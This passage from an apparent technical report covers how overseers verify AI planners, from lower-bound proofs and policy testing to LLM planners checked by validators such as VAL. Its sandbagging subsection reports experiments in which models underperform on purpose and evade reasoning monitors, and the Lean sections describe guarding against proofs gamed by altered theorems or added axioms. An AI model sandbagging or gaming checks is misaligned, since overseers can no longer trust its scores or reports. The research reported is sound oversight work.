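The usual remedy is for the network to propose a plan and a separate solver to prove the bound. The 85,900-city tour was produced this way, except that Helsgaun's heuristic proposed it instead of a network. The plan is optimal if the solver's bound equals its cost. If the solver runs out of time, the overseer still knows the most that a better plan could save.

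A good proposed tour also makes the proof easier. If including a particular leg would raise the lower bound to at least the proposed tour's length, no shorter tour uses that leg, and the checker can ignore it. In the 85,900-city problem, this left 265,259 of the 3.7 billion possible legs.

AI systems can also help build the solver if something else checks its output. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) concerns automatically written SAT solvers that specialize in particular problems. In one version, every claim that a formula has no solution must come with a VeriPB proof, which a formally verified program checks, so the overseer doesn't need to trust the solver's code.

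Another approach restricts the AI to choices that can't make a lower bound false. Pereira and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which evolved programs choose how to simplify a planning task. The planner then calculates costs in the simplified task. Reaching the goal there never costs more than in the real task, so a poor choice weakens the lower bound but can't make it false.

LeanPlan goes further by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write both the heuristic and the proof that it is admissible. The model writes them in Lean for one type of problem at a time. The proof must show that the heuristic is 0 at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action costs. These are the same comparisons as for the road map, except that the values count down to the goal instead of up from the start.

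One problem type involves a lift that carries passengers between floors. The model's heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already on board (leaving), and one for each other floor the lift still has to visit. If the lift is on floor 0 and two passengers are waiting on floor 1 to go to floor 5, the heuristic gives 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan also has six actions: the lift moves to floor 1, both passengers board, the lift moves to floor 5, and both passengers leave. No action can reduce the count by more than one, so the heuristic never overestimates the number of actions remaining.

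Lean checks the proof, and an automatic controller rejects any submission that adds axioms or skips part of the proof. The proof may assume, for example, that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan tests such assumptions on each new task before it starts. In one competition task, the test exposed an error that let two robots occupy the same tile. After Lean accepts a heuristic, the planner can reuse it on new tasks without calling the language model again or needing a new proof.

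The model produced an accepted heuristic for all 13 problem types the team tried. On 900 tasks from a 2023 competition, LeanPlan solved 281, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that gives no machine-checked guarantee. On 270 tasks of three new types, which the model can't have seen in training, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion 51. LeanPlan therefore provided its guarantee without solving fewer tasks, unlike Mugdan and colleagues' planners. But it left more than two thirds of the competition tasks unsolved, handles only tasks in which every action has the same cost, and can't certify that a task has no solution.

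## Learned policies measured against known best play

If a problem is small enough, an overseer can compute the best possible play and measure how far the planner falls short of it, even without a proof from the planner. Researchers have done this for planning tasks, chess endgames and simple board games, and the trained policies are often much further from optimal than one would expect from their success rates.

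### Checking a single action

Suppose a driver on the five-road map is at s and a policy chooses the road to b. *Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term "action optimality checking" for deciding whether such a choice is optimal. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal plan from that state begins with it.

To check an action, the simple method runs A\* twice, once from the current state and once from the state the action leads to. The action is optimal exactly when its cost plus the optimal cost from the next state equals the optimal cost from the current state. For example, the optimal cost from s is 5. Taking the road to a costs 2 and leaves 3 to go, for a total of 5, so it is optimal. Taking the road to b costs 5 and leaves 2 to go, for a total of 7, so it is a mistake.

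The second search can often stop early. Once the overseer knows that the optimal cost from s is 5, the search only needs to determine whether a route that starts with the road to b can match it. That road already has a cost of 5, so the search can stop as soon as it proves that the cost from b to t is greater than zero.

Eisenhut and colleagues' best method, AOCA\*, needs only one search. It tags every state whose cheapest known path begins with the action being checked, and it breaks ties in favour of tagged states. If the first goal state it picks has a tag, the action is optimal. It can also stop as soon as all the states waiting for expansion have tags, or none do. To check the road from s to a, it expands s and then a. Only b and t are now waiting, and the cheapest known path to each goes through a, so the search can stop and return yes without computing the cost of the best route.

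The team tested these methods on the starting states of 1,589 competition tasks, picking two actions at random in each, for a total of 3,178 questions. The table shows how many questions each method answered within 30 minutes, using three heuristics.

| Method | LM-cut | Cartesian abstractions | Merge-and-shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full A\* searches | 1,507 | 1,559 | 1,541 |
| Two searches with early stopping | 1,535 | 1,576 | 1,556 |
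| Two parallel searches and a fast planner | 1,602 | 1,643 | 1,622 |
| AOCA\* | 1,640 | 1,648 | 1,616 |

The parallel method answered fewer questions than AOCA\* with two of the three heuristics, despite having three times the computing resources. AOCA\* was often faster than an ordinary A\* search for the best plan. With LM-cut, it answered 106 questions in under a tenth of a second each, while A\* either took at least a minute or failed on each of the same tasks.

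These savings depend on the task. Eisenhut and colleagues prove that checking whether an action is optimal is PSPACE-complete, even when the overseer already knows that a plan exists. We can show the hardness by adding a new starting state with two actions to any planning task. One action enters the original task at zero cost, and the other goes straight to the goal at a higher cost than any plan without wasted steps. Entering the original task is optimal exactly when that task has a plan, so checking whether this action is optimal also decides whether the original task has a plan.

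Slightly more than half of the randomly chosen actions that AOCA\* could judge were optimal. A policy that chooses an optimal action 60% of the time may therefore be little better than chance, so we need to know how a random policy would score to interpret that figure.

### Testing a policy for bugs

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) calls a state a bug only if another policy would do better from there. The tested policy may fail to reach the goal when a plan exists, or it may reach the goal at a higher cost than necessary. Failing from a state where the goal can't be reached is not a bug.

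This definition covers everything the policy does after a state, because a series of individually good actions can still fail. For example, a policy might be judged only on whether it gets out of two connected rooms, each with an exit. If it always walks into the other room, it never leaves, even though each move is the start of some successful plan.

Confirming that a state is a bug can be as hard as finding an optimal plan, which was infeasible on most of the tasks that Steinmetz and colleagues used. They therefore relied on sound but incomplete tests, which miss some bugs. They also proved that a lower bound on cost doesn't help to confirm a bug. If a policy's plan has a cost of 7 and the lower bound is 4, the optimum might still be 7, so the tester has to find a lower-cost plan.

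Researchers tested neural-network policies in ten planning domains, on states reached by random walks. In the Gripper domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy solved all 35 tasks and reached the goal from every test state, so an overseer who checked only whether the plans were valid would have found no errors. But the researchers found a shorter plan for 90% of the test states.

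Testers can also find bugs without knowing the best play, by comparing a policy's results in one state with its results in a harder one. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* by Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) does this in three games, including one in which a car has to get through motorway traffic. If the policy gets through but crashes after the tester removes one of the other cars, the crash was avoidable, because the original manoeuvres would still have worked.

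The motorway game was simple enough to check exactly. On average, the comparison found 553 of the 589 bugs among the test states. In a moon-landing game, a search showed that at least half of the policy's crashes in the test states were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a bug would have greatly overstated the number of bugs.

Eniser and colleagues decided by hand which changes make a game easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that works this out from the description of a planning task. The program can also prove how much easier one state is than another. Suppose it proves that the optimal cost from state t is at least 3 lower than from state s. If the policy's plan from s costs 10, the optimal cost from s is at most 10, so the optimal cost from t is at most 7. If the policy's plan from t costs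 9, that plan is not optimal.

This method was compared with others that search for better plans. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, the strongest combined method flagged 35% of the test states. A simpler method, which tries a few different opening moves and then follows the policy, flagged 60%, and all the methods together flagged 69%. Passing any one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a policy's plan is optimal.

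Training a policy produces many intermediate versions, which can be used to test it. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, by Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), compares a policy with 20 other versions from the same training run. If another version finds a better way to complete the second half of the policy's plan, the whole plan is suboptimal, even if that version's own full plan is no better.

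In Blocksworld, these comparisons flagged 68.5% of the states from which the policy reached the goal, while the best older method flagged 33.4%. Sievers and colleagues combined the old and new methods and flagged between 18% and 80% of such states, depending on the domain. In Miconic, the lift domain from the previous section, the policy solved all 70 tasks, but its plans were suboptimal from at least 63% of the states tested.

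Versions of a policy from one training run can share weaknesses. In Sokoban, comparing versions identified only 5.3% of the solved states as bugs, while searching for better plans identified 28.5%.

Bug counts can also help developers choose which version of a policy to use. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) tested policies during training as well as at the end, and this led more reliably to good final policies.

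### Solved games

Chess endgame tablebases let researchers count a program's mistakes exactly. A move is a mistake if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in endgames with three or four pieces. They counted wrong moves by an intermediate and a strong version of the program, each with and without search. Haque's thesis of the same year extended the comparison to five pieces.

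AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses this information to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes an experiment with AlphaZero in a game that ends in a draw under best play. With search, the program quickly became strong against a perfect opponent. When the network chose moves alone, its results dropped considerably. The network had not learned optimal play, and search was making up for its errors.

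Search can't correct every error the network makes, because the network also influences which moves the program searches. In a puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate, and 92.5% of those positions followed a single first move. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports a game against Stockfish, a rival engine, in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves. A conventional chess search, which considers every reply unless it can prove the reply doesn't matter, would typically find such a checkmate almost at once.

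These engines have since improved, but more recent tests on solved games show the same kind of gap. Kong and colleagues also tested the Connect Four network from the first section on positions reached by random moves. It matched the solver in 33 of 56 cases, or 59%, compared with 78.5% in complete games.

They ran the same experiment on Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it and all the squares below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. An exact solver gives each position a number, the smallest whole number that doesn't belong to any position one move away. The poisoned square alone has the number 0. A row of two squares can lead only to that position, so its number is 1. A row of three can lead to a 0 or a 1, so its number is 2. A player who faces a 0 loses against best play, so the winning strategy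 is always to leave the opponent a 0.

On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In the games that Kong and colleagues traced on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, AlphaZero made the right move every time it had a winning one. This accuracy didn't carry over to boards with one more column, where copying doesn't work. AlphaZero made a mistake on the first move of all 60 games on 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 boards, and it matched the solver on 61% of moves on the 9 by 10 board and 47% on the 10 by 11 board.

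### Beating a superhuman Go program

Nobody can solve Go on a full board, so testers have to find mistakes another way. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their co-authors trained an adversarial policy, a neural network built solely to beat one opponent. The opponent was KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversarial policy eventually won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

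Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the strategy and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The adversaries won 91% of games against the version trained on the examples, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a version with a different network design. The defences worked against some of the old attacks but not against new ones, most of which were variations on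 the same idea.

KataGo's earlier wins were real, but a win rate measures only how a program plays in the positions its usual opponents reach. An overseer who had seen KataGo win thousands of games against professionals would have had no evidence about how it handles rings of stones, because strong players rarely create them. The same applies to any learned planner whose users might behave differently from its testers.

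### Underperforming on purpose

The policies above play badly because of gaps in what they learned, but a language model can also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an experiment Apollo Research published in December 2024, models took an arithmetic test after reading a document saying that high scores would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well.

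Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel tested in 2025 whether a second model could detect underperformance by reading a model's written reasoning. They told models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and warned them that a monitor was watching. When the models did lower their scores, the monitor missed 16% to 36% of cases, depending on the model.

In a larger test, also published in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a game between two teams. One team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Training a model on a single correct example of the task consistently restored the hidden performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding any abilities, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding them.

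These were all artificial cases, in which researchers gave the models instructions, training or a strong incentive to underperform. They show that current models can underperform in this way and that it is difficult to detect, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

An overseer with a proved lower bound doesn't need to know why a plan is poor. On the road map, where the lower bound of 5 is also the optimum, a route of cost 7 is 2 above the optimum whether the planner couldn't find a better route or chose not to return one. The planner's explanation can't change this gap, because neither the bound nor the route's total cost depends on it.

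If the bound is weak, the overseer can still refuse to accept the route as optimal, but can't fault the planner, because the gap may come from the bound. Even an exact bound shows only a shortfall on the problem at hand. The overseer doesn't learn from it what else the planner can do, and still lacks the better plan if the bound came without one.

### Sampled states and small problems

The share of tested states that reveal bugs depends heavily on which states testers choose. Steinmetz and colleagues compared ordinary random walks with walks biased towards states where the policy performs badly. In Blocksworld, the policy failed on solvable states that made up 8.5% of the states from the ordinary walks and 64.4% of those from the biased walks. Both figures are correct, but neither is the policy's error rate in real use, where users decide which states come up.

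Finding no errors can be just as misleading. Kong and colleagues trained another version of their Chomp program with extra guidance from the exact solver. On the 10 by 11 board, this version played 60 complete games without a mistake, but it chose a wrong move in six of 35 positions reached by random moves.

If a policy makes no mistakes in 300 randomly drawn states, the overseer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1% on states drawn the same way. This bound gives no protection against an opponent who searches for the states where the policy errs, as KataGo's adversaries did, or against a planner that performs well in tests and badly elsewhere.

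Exact checks also require too much computation on large tasks, where a learned planner is most useful. Even AOCA\* left nearly half of its 3,178 questions unanswered after 30 minutes each, and most of the competition tasks they came from were far smaller than a national delivery network. Eisenhut and colleagues suggest checking a policy's decisions on smaller tasks of the same type. This can reveal mistakes that the policy probably also makes on large tasks, but not mistakes that appear only on tasks too large to solve.

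## Language-model planners with exact checkers

Each policy in the previous section plays one game or handles one type of task, but a large language model can attempt any planning problem described to it. Researchers have tested this ability since 2022, mostly on problems where a program can check every answer exactly.

### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. A domain file lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model receives both files, or a description of them in English, and writes a plan. A validator such as VAL simulates the plan one action at a time. A classical planner, which is an ordinary search program, computes the optimal cost.

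In the three-block example from the section on complexity theory, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If a model's plan starts by moving A onto B, the validator rejects it because C is on top of A. A plan that moves C onto B, then C to the table, then B onto C, and then A onto B is valid but takes four moves. The classical planner finds a three-move plan, so the four-move plan is suboptimal.

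Researchers can judge optimality this way only for problems that a search program can solve or whose optimal cost they can work out by hand.

### Invalid, suboptimal and optimal plans

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) sorts models' answers in this way on problems with extra constraints. Its program first solves an ordinary planning task with SymK, an optimal planner. It then adds constraints that rule out SymK's plan but leave the task solvable, and runs SymK again to find the new optimal cost. In one task, an agent has to reach a red ball in a grid of rooms, and the shortest plan has four actions. With three added constraints, one of which keeps a green door locked, the shortest plan has 14 actions.

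The checker marks a plan invalid if an action's preconditions don't hold, if the plan breaks a constraint or if it misses the goal. It marks a valid plan suboptimal if the plan is longer than SymK's, and optimal otherwise. The table shows some results on single-constraint problems for models that answer without extended reasoning.

| Model and domain | Invalid | Suboptimal | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
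| GPT-4.1, block stacking | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1, grid of rooms | 74% | 9% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grid of rooms | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3, household tasks | 79% | 6% | 15% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. OpenAI's o3 returned an optimal plan for 76% of the block-stacking problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. With ten constraints, most of the models tested did not return even a valid plan for most problems.

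The team could read the reasoning of one of these models, DeepSeek-R1. The model looked for a plan that satisfied all the constraints and then tried to shorten it. Unlike A\*, it didn't keep several alternatives open at once, so it couldn't establish that a plan was the shortest possible.

Before checking a plan, the program replaces any action in the wrong format with the most similar action that exists in the domain. This hardly affected o3 and GPT-5, which nearly always used the right format. But in some domains, at least half of the plans from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed such repairs. The checker is still sound for the repaired plan, but the repair may have changed the plan's meaning.

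### From PlanBench to frontier models

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their co-authors introduced in 2022, was the first widely used test of this kind. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34% of PlanBench's 600 block-stacking problems. When the prompt asked for an optimal plan, GPT-4 found one for 33%. The two rates are probably so close because the problems have at most five blocks, which leaves little room for unnecessary moves in a valid plan. GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of the problems when the actions had misleading names.

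In 2024, members of the same group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. It wrote valid plans for 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. On larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, its success rate fell to about 24%. The group also gave it 100 problems with no solution. It recognized 27 of them and wrote full plans for 54, all of which a validator would reject.

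Later models have continued to improve on the renamed problems, though unevenly. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5 produced valid plans for 82.0% of them, Claude 4.6 for 60.5% and GPT-5.2 for only 6.2%. GPT-5.2's result is far below what o1-preview achieved two years earlier, so it may reflect the prompt or the reasoning settings more than the model's ability.

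Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking, Sokoban, a lift, planetary rovers and deliveries by truck. The largest block-stacking task has 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

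Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the files with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer guess what an action does from a name such as "drive". The table includes models from a later revision of the paper.

| Planner | Valid plans, original names (of 360) | Valid plans, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, a common classical baseline | 204 | 204 |
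| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, so the progress in three years is very large. But the totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 30, but only 16 of the rover tasks, compared with 31.

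Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight domains in its reasoning. For example, it worked out from the structure of a task about pushing things around a grid that it must be Sokoban. In the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with the original ones, so memory of familiar domains can't explain most of its success.

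### Valid plans are often not optimal

Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success. They note that in block stacking, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal. This always works, but it can take many more moves than necessary. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured both rates for Gemini 3 Pro on large block-stacking problems. An optimal planner, A\* with the LM-cut heuristic, solved none of them within its limit of 60 seconds, so the team chose problems whose optimal cost follows from a formula:

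optimal cost = 2 × (number of blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

Here the goal is to build a single tower from chosen blocks, each of which starts in a different tower. Removing a covering block takes two actions, one to lift it off and one to put it on the table. The bottom goal block is already on the table, and each of the other goal blocks takes two actions to move into place. With two goal blocks, one covered by two blocks and the other by one, the plan takes 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8 actions. No plan can be shorter, because all of these blocks have to move and each move takes at least two actions.

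When the number of goal blocks rose from 4 to 220, Gemini wrote a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and an optimal plan for 21%. In a variant with two goal blocks in each tower, it still wrote valid plans for about 58% of the problems but optimal plans for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than optimal.

The abstract says that language models track the optimum with "near-perfect precision". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's rates, which imply that nearly two thirds of Gemini's valid plans in the main test were suboptimal.

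### The LLM-Modulo loop

If a model's plans are only sometimes valid and a sound checker can identify the valid ones, the obvious remedy is to let the model try again. Kambhampati and his co-authors developed this idea into a design called LLM-Modulo in a 2024 position paper.

1. People write the specification, with help from the language model if they want it.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. A converter puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
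4. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics, such as VAL, test whether the plan is correct, and soft critics comment on matters such as style.
5. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The system returns a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it. If those critics are sound and cover the whole specification, every returned plan is valid, even if the model is unreliable. A poor model can still make the loop slow or prevent it from finding an answer. A valid plan may also be suboptimal unless one of the critics compares its cost with a lower bound.

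In the group's tests, VAL's feedback raised GPT-4's success rate to 82% in block stacking and 70% in a delivery domain within 15 rounds. With misleading names, the success rate reached only about 10%. The loop can prompt for valid plans and select them, but it works only if the model can write one.

### Self-criticism and a sound external checker

Writing a checker takes work, so it would be convenient if the model could criticize its own plans. In 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested whether GPT-4 could do this. They used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and graph colouring, in which connected points in a network must have different colours. They also used PlanBench's two versions of block stacking.

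In one condition, GPT-4 answered once. In another, it criticized and revised its answer until it judged the answer correct, for up to 15 rounds. In a third, a sound checker replaced the self-criticism and reported the first error it found. In a fourth, GPT-4 received the original prompt up to 25 times without feedback, and a sound checker picked out a correct answer if there was one.

| Task | One answer | Self-criticism | Sound checker with feedback | Repeated attempts and a sound checker |
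|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Block stacking, misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-criticism lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, GPT-4 often rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. In block stacking, it accepted wrong answers instead. In an earlier experiment by the same group, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 wrong plans it judged, so the loop often stopped too early.

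The last column shows that most of the improvement came from having a checker that could identify correct answers, rather than from its feedback. On three of the tasks, GPT-4 did at least as well when it tried again without being told what was wrong, although it had more attempts. The error messages clearly helped only in ordinary block stacking.

Reasoning models check and revise their work before answering, and their first answers are valid much more often than GPT-4's were. An external checker still improves on those answers, at least for the small models tested in *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared single answers from three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with their answers after up to three rounds of feedback from VAL, using 500 tasks in five domains.

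| Model size (parameters) | One answer | With feedback from VAL |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| 14 billion | 54.8% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion | 82.8% | 92.6% |

The smallest model was too weak to make much use of the feedback, and the largest had the fewest errors left to correct. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 500 tasks.

Xu and colleagues also interrupted the models during their reasoning to extract the current plan and check it. On average, the models went on to revise fewer than 37% of the plans that contained an impossible action. In 27 of the largest model's 32 failures in the lift domain, it had reached a valid plan and then abandoned it. The extraction agreed with human readers in 87.5% of the cases they examined, and the remaining errors can't account for such a consistent pattern. The largest model's success rate rose to 98.4% when VAL checked the reasoning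 as it progressed, stopped it at the first valid plan and reported errors as they arose, and the model was also allowed three rounds.

The frontier models of 2026 are far stronger than these models and may be better at criticizing their own plans. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote no valid plan for 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, and its confidence in a plan is no substitute for simulating the plan, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

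A sound checker is less clearly necessary when the plans serve only as training examples. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model reasoned at length about block-stacking problems. The same model was then trained on 24 of its plans that VAL had accepted, so that it could answer without the long reasoning. Its valid answers rose from 1 to 57 out of 80. In a first comparison, plans chosen by VAL made better training examples than plans the model chose itself, but the advantage didn't persist across eight further training runs. The two methods also had limited room to differ, because 13 of the 24 problems had only one candidate plan. VAL still had to check the trained model's answers.

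### Proving a planning program correct for a whole domain

An overseer can avoid checking every plan separately by asking the model for a program that solves every task in a domain, together with a proof that the program is correct. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs for particular programs.

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, use GPT-5.6 Sol to write both the program and the proof in Lean. In the spanner domain, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten some loose nuts. Each spanner works only once. The program's strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. The theorem has the same form in every domain:

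> For every starting state s and goal g that satisfy the domain's constraints, the program's plan can be carried out from s and reaches g.

The constraints define which tasks the theorem covers. For the spanner domain, they require, among other things, that the path has no loops and that there are at least as many spanners as nuts. Without the second condition, the theorem would be false, because some tasks would have no solution.

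GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working program for all 13 domains the team tried and an accepted proof for 12 of them, including block stacking, the lift domain, rovers and spanners. It wrote and corrected seven of the proofs as a whole. For the other five, it outlined the proof, then filled in and repaired the parts one at a time. Producing the program and proof took between 9 and 54 minutes per domain. The model found no proof for Transport, a delivery domain, although its program solved every task in the easy and medium test sets.

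Before the model began, the team wrote the constraints, supplied facts that stay true throughout a task, and gave the model a strategy they had already checked and, where necessary, corrected. They also left out a domain in which language models struggle to find a general strategy. The 12 out of 13 result therefore measures how well the model can implement and prove a known solution, not how often it can solve a new domain unaided.

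The team also had to prevent the model from getting a proof accepted through tricks such as changing the theorem or adding a convenient axiom. An automatic check confirms that the theorem is worded exactly as required and depends only on Lean's standard axioms. The pipeline also rejects custom notation that could change the theorem's meaning and rechecks the finished code from scratch.

The theorem guarantees that the spanner strategy's plans are valid for infinitely many tasks, but not that they are optimal. With five spanners and two nuts, for example, the strategy picks up three spanners it doesn't need.

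A mistake in the constraints can also make the theorem useless. If the constraints required every nut to be both loose and tight at the start, no task with a nut would satisfy them, and the theorem would hold for such tasks even if the program did nothing. An overseer can guard against this by checking that some real tasks satisfy the constraints.

### Valid plans for the wrong problem

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the formal problem is written correctly. An ordinary user has only an English description, which a person or a model must translate into PDDL. Benchmarks avoid this step because researchers write the formal problem first and derive the English description from it.

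Suppose a dispatcher writes, "Deliver both parcels and bring the van back to the depot." A language model translates this into a goal that puts each parcel at its address but omits the van's return. A classical planner then finds a plan that ends with the van at the last customer. VAL accepts the plan, and a lower bound proves it optimal. Both results are correct for the translated problem, but the plan doesn't do what the dispatcher asked.

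The planner can't detect that a translation has left out part of the goal. Any plan that meets the full goal also meets the shorter one, so a solvable problem stays solvable. The planner also reports nothing unusual if the translation invents a road. If the translation omits a road that the van needs, the planner finds no solution, so the user at least learns that something is wrong.

Such errors can be very common. In Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Max Zuo and colleagues, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Of the resulting files, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. An overseer who trusted every solvable file would have accepted the wrong problem about three times out of four.

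Jiang and colleagues tested smaller models on 1,000 descriptions from 13 domains. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote files that a program could read for 76.3% of them, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of the readable files. Training on correct translations raised these rates to 85.7% and 80.1%. Adding up to five rounds of feedback from a planner made little difference. The files still differed from the correct ones, sharing on average 82.8% of the facts that appeared in either file.

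These descriptions came from templates that spell out every object, fact and goal, so they are easier to translate than a dispatcher's email. The trained model still made mistakes, and the feedback meant to repair them indicates only whether its file is readable and solvable. If a road is missing, the model can make the problem solvable by adding either the right road or any other road that reaches the goal.

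Jiang and colleagues also compared this method with asking large models for a plan directly. With Fast Downward doing the planning, the small Llama model succeeded on 87.3% of PlanBench's renamed problems, while GLM-5, the best of the large models, succeeded on 82.0%. But they define planner success as solving the problem in the model's own file, even if that is the wrong problem. If the comparison uses that definition, it favours the translation method.

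The starting state can be wrong as well as the goal. In a demonstration by Xu and colleagues, a model generates a description of which block is on which from a photograph, and a robot arm then carries out a plan that VAL has verified. If the description is wrong, VAL checks the plan against the wrong arrangement of blocks. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover such errors.

An overseer can test a translation with plans already known to be good or bad. A plan the dispatcher knows is good should pass, and one that leaves the van at the last customer should fail. In the example, the second plan passes, which reveals the missing goal. This test finds only the omissions that someone thinks to check for, so a person who knows the task should also read the formal goal, which is usually much shorter than the plan.

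## Experiments with fallible checkers

VAL never accepts an invalid plan, but nobody can write such a checker for an essay, a business strategy or most software. For these, the overseer has to rely on a person, a set of tests or another model, each of which sometimes accepts a wrong answer. How far the overseer can trust an accepted answer depends on the planner as well as the checker.

### How many accepted answers are right

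Let p be the share of the planner's answers that are right. The checker's true-accept rate, t, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-accept rate, f, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose t is 90% and f is 2%. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers from each of two planners.

| | Planner right 5% of the time | Planner right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 100 |
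| Wrong answers | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Right answers accepted | 450 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 190 | 198 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 70% | 31% |

Out of all answers, a share pt are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. So

share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The checker is equally good in both columns, but the second planner's accepted answers are less reliable because that planner produces many more wrong answers for each right one. Any planner is right less often on harder problems, so its accepted answers are least reliable on the hardest problems, where the overseer most needs help.

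Lowering f helps much more than raising t. Cutting f from 2% to 0.2% would increase the second planner's figure from 31% to 82%, while a checker that accepted every right answer would increase it only to 34%.

The language model that judged drone-scheduling formulations in the first section accepted 35 of the 39 correct ones and one of the 34 incorrect ones, so 97% of those it accepted were correct. But more than half of the formulations it judged were correct. If only 1% had been, about 24% of those it accepted would have been correct at the same error rates.

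### Trying again until the checker accepts

When the checker rejects an answer, the overseer can ask the planner to try again. With the planner that is right 1% of the time, the checker accepts 2.88% of attempts, so it takes about 35 attempts on average to get an accepted answer. If the attempts are independent, that answer has only a 31% chance of being right, no matter how many attempts it took.

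Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each task's original tests as the checker, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which accepted programs were right. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also dropped everything after the decimal point. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

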